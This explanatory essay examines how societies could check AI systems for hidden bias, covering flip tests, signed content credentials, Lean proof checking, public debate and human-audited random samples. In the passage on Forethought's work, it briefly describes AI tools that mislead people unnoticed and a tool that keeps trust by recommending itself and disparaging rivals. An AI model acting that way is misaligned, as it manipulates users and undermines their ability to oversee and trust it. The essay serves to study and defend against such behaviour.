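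Tests of AI honesty would include "flip tests", which swap the names in otherwise identical cases. If a chatbot gave a housing plan 7 out of 10 when one party proposed it and 5 when another did, anyone could see the difference without asking an AI judge. Other tests would score whether a summary included representative points from each side. If a language model did the scoring, it could miss any slant it shared with the model being tested.

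In comments on Forethought's newsletter, a reader said that much depended on whether people trusted the models not to be subtly biased. The reply was that developers would partly find out as they went along, that they could fix problems by updating the models or changing their instructions, and that honesty tests would help. The reader still worried that half the public would see even a fair model as left-wing and the other half as right-wing, and proposed building a separate model with fully public training data.

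Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools mislead people without anyone noticing, and acknowledges that using AI to judge AI creates a regress. It adds that a tool that wins trust early could keep it by recommending itself and disparaging competing tools. Its remedies include tools that outsiders can audit and development by organisations whose incentives match the public's, but it says it has no clear picture yet of how to solve the problem.

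Developers could discover biases as they go when users notice and complain about them. To detect a subtle slant that several models share, developers would need some evidence from outside those models, and the sketches don't specify where most of it would come from.

It is also unclear who would run the tools. Forethought expects that most people won't seek them out, so it suggests building them into platforms or offering them to experts. A commenter on the post by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues said that browser extensions almost never catch on, though about 30% of internet users have ad blockers. But if a search company built a provenance tool into its own results, it would control both the answer and the means of checking it. As a compromise, Forethought suggests that smaller organisations with better incentives test the tools that richer companies build. This seems sensible, since testing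 a tool can cost much less than building one.

### Checks that work whoever made the content

An archive's fingerprint can show that a file has not changed, and a digital signature also shows who vouched for it. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. A program uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the file, and anyone can use the public key and ordinary software to confirm that the signature belongs to that exact file. As long as the cryptography is sound and the key stays secret, nobody else can produce a valid signature for an altered version.

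Content credentials apply this to photographs, recordings and documents. They are signed records of where an item came from and how people have edited it, in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* signs still photographs as the camera takes them and can check that the subject was a real, three-dimensional object instead of a picture on a screen. As of December 2026, it does not cover video. The software library *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* adds credentials to text as invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. If a newspaper signed its story about the housing bill, a reader could compare an AI summary with exactly what the paper had published.

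According to C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2025), credentials establish only whether the information about an item's origin is well-formed, not whether it is true, and trust in a record depends on who signed it. Even an item with an accurate record can be slanted. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that a genuine image can mislead out of context and that AI-generated content can be trustworthy. A signature on a one-sided summary would prove which company's system wrote it but would not reveal the missing facts.

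Digital signatures could help auditors. If a company's chatbot signed and dated each answer, the company would have trouble denying a record that a user had donated to an auditor. Signatures can also protect firsthand evidence. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (小寺, 2026), an article about wartime Ukraine, argues that the main use of C2PA credentials is shifting from exposing fakes to proving that real footage is real.

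Signed credentials work only if camera makers, software companies and publishers support the same standard, and signing may put people at risk. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker gives her name and email address when she installs editing software that adds credentials. Later she wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the credentials might identify her. If signing became compulsory, some witnesses might keep their evidence to themselves.

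Unlike signatures, proof checkers can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the community behind the computer language Lean, reports that the proof was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

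Nobody had to read the whole proof, because a computer can check every step of a proof in Lean. Lean's core is a fairly small program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the step, and whatever the reason for writing it. Lean's community certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that separate computer checks confirmed both the proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

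People still have to check that the statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions, which mathematicians can do by reading a tiny part of the text. They also have to trust the checking program, but people can inspect it and write a second one to compare. So a result can come from an AI system that nobody trusts and still be as certain as any in mathematics.

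Most public questions have no such checker because they lack an exact statement, starting points that everyone accepts, and rules that settle whether one thing follows from another. "The housing bill would slow construction" has none of these. People would first have to agree on how much slowing counts, over what period and compared with what. Then they would need evidence about builders' behaviour, which can't be derived from axioms. A program could confirm that a 5% cap limits the increase on a $2,000 rent to $100. It could also confirm that a forecast follows from an economist's assumptions, but those assumptions could be slanted.

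Some questions fall in between. Anyone with the data can recalculate a published average, and anyone can later compare a forecast with what happened. It would help if AI companies and governments made more claims that can be checked in these ways. But they could choose which claims to make checkable, and readers might then give too much weight to whatever was easiest to verify.

### Contest among people

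Where no program can settle a question, people can at least argue about it. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* (Williams, 2026) defends such argument against what it calls the "techno-legal" approach, in which governments or platforms use AI to identify misinformation and then correct, hide or delete it. Williams objects that developers can't confirm that the AI's method is reliable unless they already know which claims are misinformation, which is a version of the problem of the criterion.

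Williams thinks deferring to experts doesn't fully solve this. Scientists agree most firmly on matters such as the structure of DNA, which politics is rarely about. On harder questions, someone has to decide which experts count and how much agreement is enough.

Williams would rather rely on "knowledge intermediaries", the journalists, podcasters, campaign groups and others who carry information from researchers to the public. They would openly challenge one another, and AI would be one more fallible intermediary with no power to overrule the rest. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* uses the phrase "killer vaccine" as an example. European figures show about one reported death for every 100,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine, but the vaccine did not necessarily cause those deaths, and people who call it a killer are applying a standard of safety that is seldom applied elsewhere. Someone who knows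 why a particular audience finds the phrase convincing may answer it better than an automatic label would.

Contest is especially good at exposing omissions, which AI fact-checking handles badly. If a summary left out that the housing bill exempts new buildings for 15 years, a tenants' union would have good reason to point it out. No one would need to decide in advance what a balanced summary contains or set up a new institution, though newspapers and campaign groups need money to keep going.

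The argument depends on the intermediaries having different sources of information. Many newspapers and most fact-checking organisations already use AI for some of their work. If the tenants' union and the builders' association both asked the same model to research the bill, they could argue fiercely and still both miss whatever the model had left out. Debate is a much better check when at least one side has read the bill or talked to people it affects.

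Williams also raises a "symmetry problem": dishonest intermediaries can copy whatever honest ones do to win trust. The paper replies that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, and that pretending to have one is worse than leaving the argument open. This is a reasonable argument against giving one AI system the last word. It is less helpful for finding out whether steering is happening, because a public argument can go on for years without establishing which side is right.

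AI can also imitate a contest between views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chatbots show users several characters at once, such as a sceptic, an optimist and a fact-checker. This might get people to think harder before accepting an answer. But the characters would typically run on the same model, so they could disagree and still share its slant. The paper cites an experiment in which several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than one did, and warns that an unbalanced group of characters could increase the pressure to conform.

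Marchal and colleagues suggest something similar for disputes between AI agents. A third agent would examine both agents' records, give a verdict, and log its reasoning for people to inspect. The log would be useful, but the verdict would be as exposed to shared errors as any other AI check.

### Keeping people in practice

People can challenge an AI system's account only if some of them can still find things out without it. A newspaper whose reporters had used AI to research every story for ten years could not easily go back to working without AI, and it might not realise which skills it had lost. Marchal and colleagues warn that a decline in people's skills could take years to show.

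One proposal is to pay for "human epistemic stewards", including librarians, editors, academics and public-interest journalists. Another is to create "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge vetted by people and maintained by libraries, universities and heritage organisations. People could use such a collection to identify false statements about established facts without relying on AI, provided that the curators didn't use AI to choose or summarise its contents. It would be less useful for checking claims about a new housing bill, which no collection of settled knowledge covers.

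Marchal and colleagues also want this work to supply material for future AI systems, which could conflict with using it as a check. A model trained on the whole collection would do well on questions drawn from it but might still be slanted on everything else. The curators would need to keep part of the collection away from AI companies and use it only for testing.

Independent checks depend on people who regularly work without AI as much as on collections. A newsroom could have its reporters research one story in twenty without AI, from documents and interviews, to find events and objections that AI summaries leave out. Survey organisations could keep some interviewers who visit people at home and could detect a change in opinion. Archives could keep staff who can find and compare documents without an AI search tool, and who could show that a summary misrepresents the past.

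A public body or foundation could also pay a standing group of people to live without AI, as far as possible, and answer the same questions every year. They would be an imperfect comparison group, and it would be best to recruit them soon. None of this would pay for itself. For example, a newsroom that worked more slowly than its competitors would lose money in any year when nothing was wrong, so it would probably need outside funding.

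### Would independence cost accuracy?

The most serious objection to these institutions is that AI may check claims better than the people it replaces. Suppose an AI system judges 95% of factual claims correctly and human fact-checkers judge 80% correctly. A society that insisted on human checking would get four times as many wrong verdicts, and its checking would be slower and more expensive. It would be accepting definite harm now to guard against a slant in the AI's verdicts that might not exist.

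This is a good reason to use the AI system every day, but not for people to stop checking altogether, because they can test the system on a small sample while it does most of the work. Laboratories calibrate instruments in much the same way, comparing a few readings with a separate standard and relying on the instrument the rest of the time.

People can do this even if they make more mistakes than the system they are testing. For example, an AI might judge a million claims about housing a year, while people independently judge a random 2,000 of them. If the AI gets 100 of the 2,000 wrong, the people get 400 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 460 claims, and the AI will be right about 380 of those. But each disagreement also has a direction, since the AI's verdict is either better for the tenants' side or better for the landlords' side than the human one.

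| | AI's verdict better for tenants | AI's verdict better for landlords |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors fall evenly | 230 | 230 |
| All the AI's errors favour landlords | 190 | 270 |

If neither the AI nor the people leaned either way, chance would produce a split more uneven than about 251 to 209 only one time in twenty. A split of 270 to 190 would therefore be strong evidence of a slant, even though the people were wrong four times as often as the AI, because their errors add noise to both sides while the AI's errors all fall on one.

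At half an hour per claim, checking the sample would take people 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. Judging all million claims would take 500,000 hours. The sample would not have to grow even if the AI judged a billion claims, because its precision depends almost entirely on how many claims people check.

This also answers part of Williams's objection to testing, which is that developers can test only a very small sample of an AI system's decisions and so can improve its judgement only within a small range. A random sample gives a good estimate of how often the other decisions are wrong and which way the errors lean, though it can't show which of those decisions are wrong. The objection is stronger for rare topics. If only one claim in 10,000 is about rent control, a general sample of 2,000 will probably include none, so people have to draw a separate sample for each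 topic they care about.

A small sample can also correct the AI's figures. Suppose an AI system reads a million news articles and finds that 40% of them warn that rent control slows building. People carefully read 1,000 of the articles, chosen at random, and find the warning in 46%, while the AI finds it in 41% of the same 1,000. The correction is

corrected share = AI's share of all articles + (people's share of the sample − AI's share of the sample)

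which gives 40% + (46% − 41%) = 45%. If the people and the AI disagreed on 9% of the articles, this estimate would have a typical error of about 0.9 percentage points. The people's reading alone would have a typical error of 1.6 points, and they would have to read about 2,800 articles to do as well. Here the independent sample makes the result more accurate than either the people or the AI could make it alone, at least if careful reading is a fair standard.

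The method requires someone other than the AI's owner to choose the sample at random, after the AI has recorded its verdicts, so that the owner can't prepare for it. The people checking the sample must not see those verdicts, and they have to look for evidence themselves, since a slanted search would mislead them in the same direction as the AI. Their own mistakes must not favor one side either. Recruiting people with different views on rent control would help, as would testing them on claims whose answers are already known.

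Weaker slants take much more work to detect. If 70 of the AI's 100 errors favoured landlords and 30 favoured tenants, people would need to check about 7,000 claims rather than 2,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting the slant. Omissions take longer to judge than factual claims, because someone has to find out what a summary could have included.

Even so, covering 50 topics with 2,000 claims each would take about 25 full-time people. Several universities, libraries or statistics offices could afford to run their own programmes, preferably in more than one country, so that no single company or government could stop them all. Staff would be harder to find if nobody else still did this kind of work without AI. The programmes would employ too few people to keep the skills alive by themselves, so they would depend on newsrooms, archives and survey organisations to train staff.
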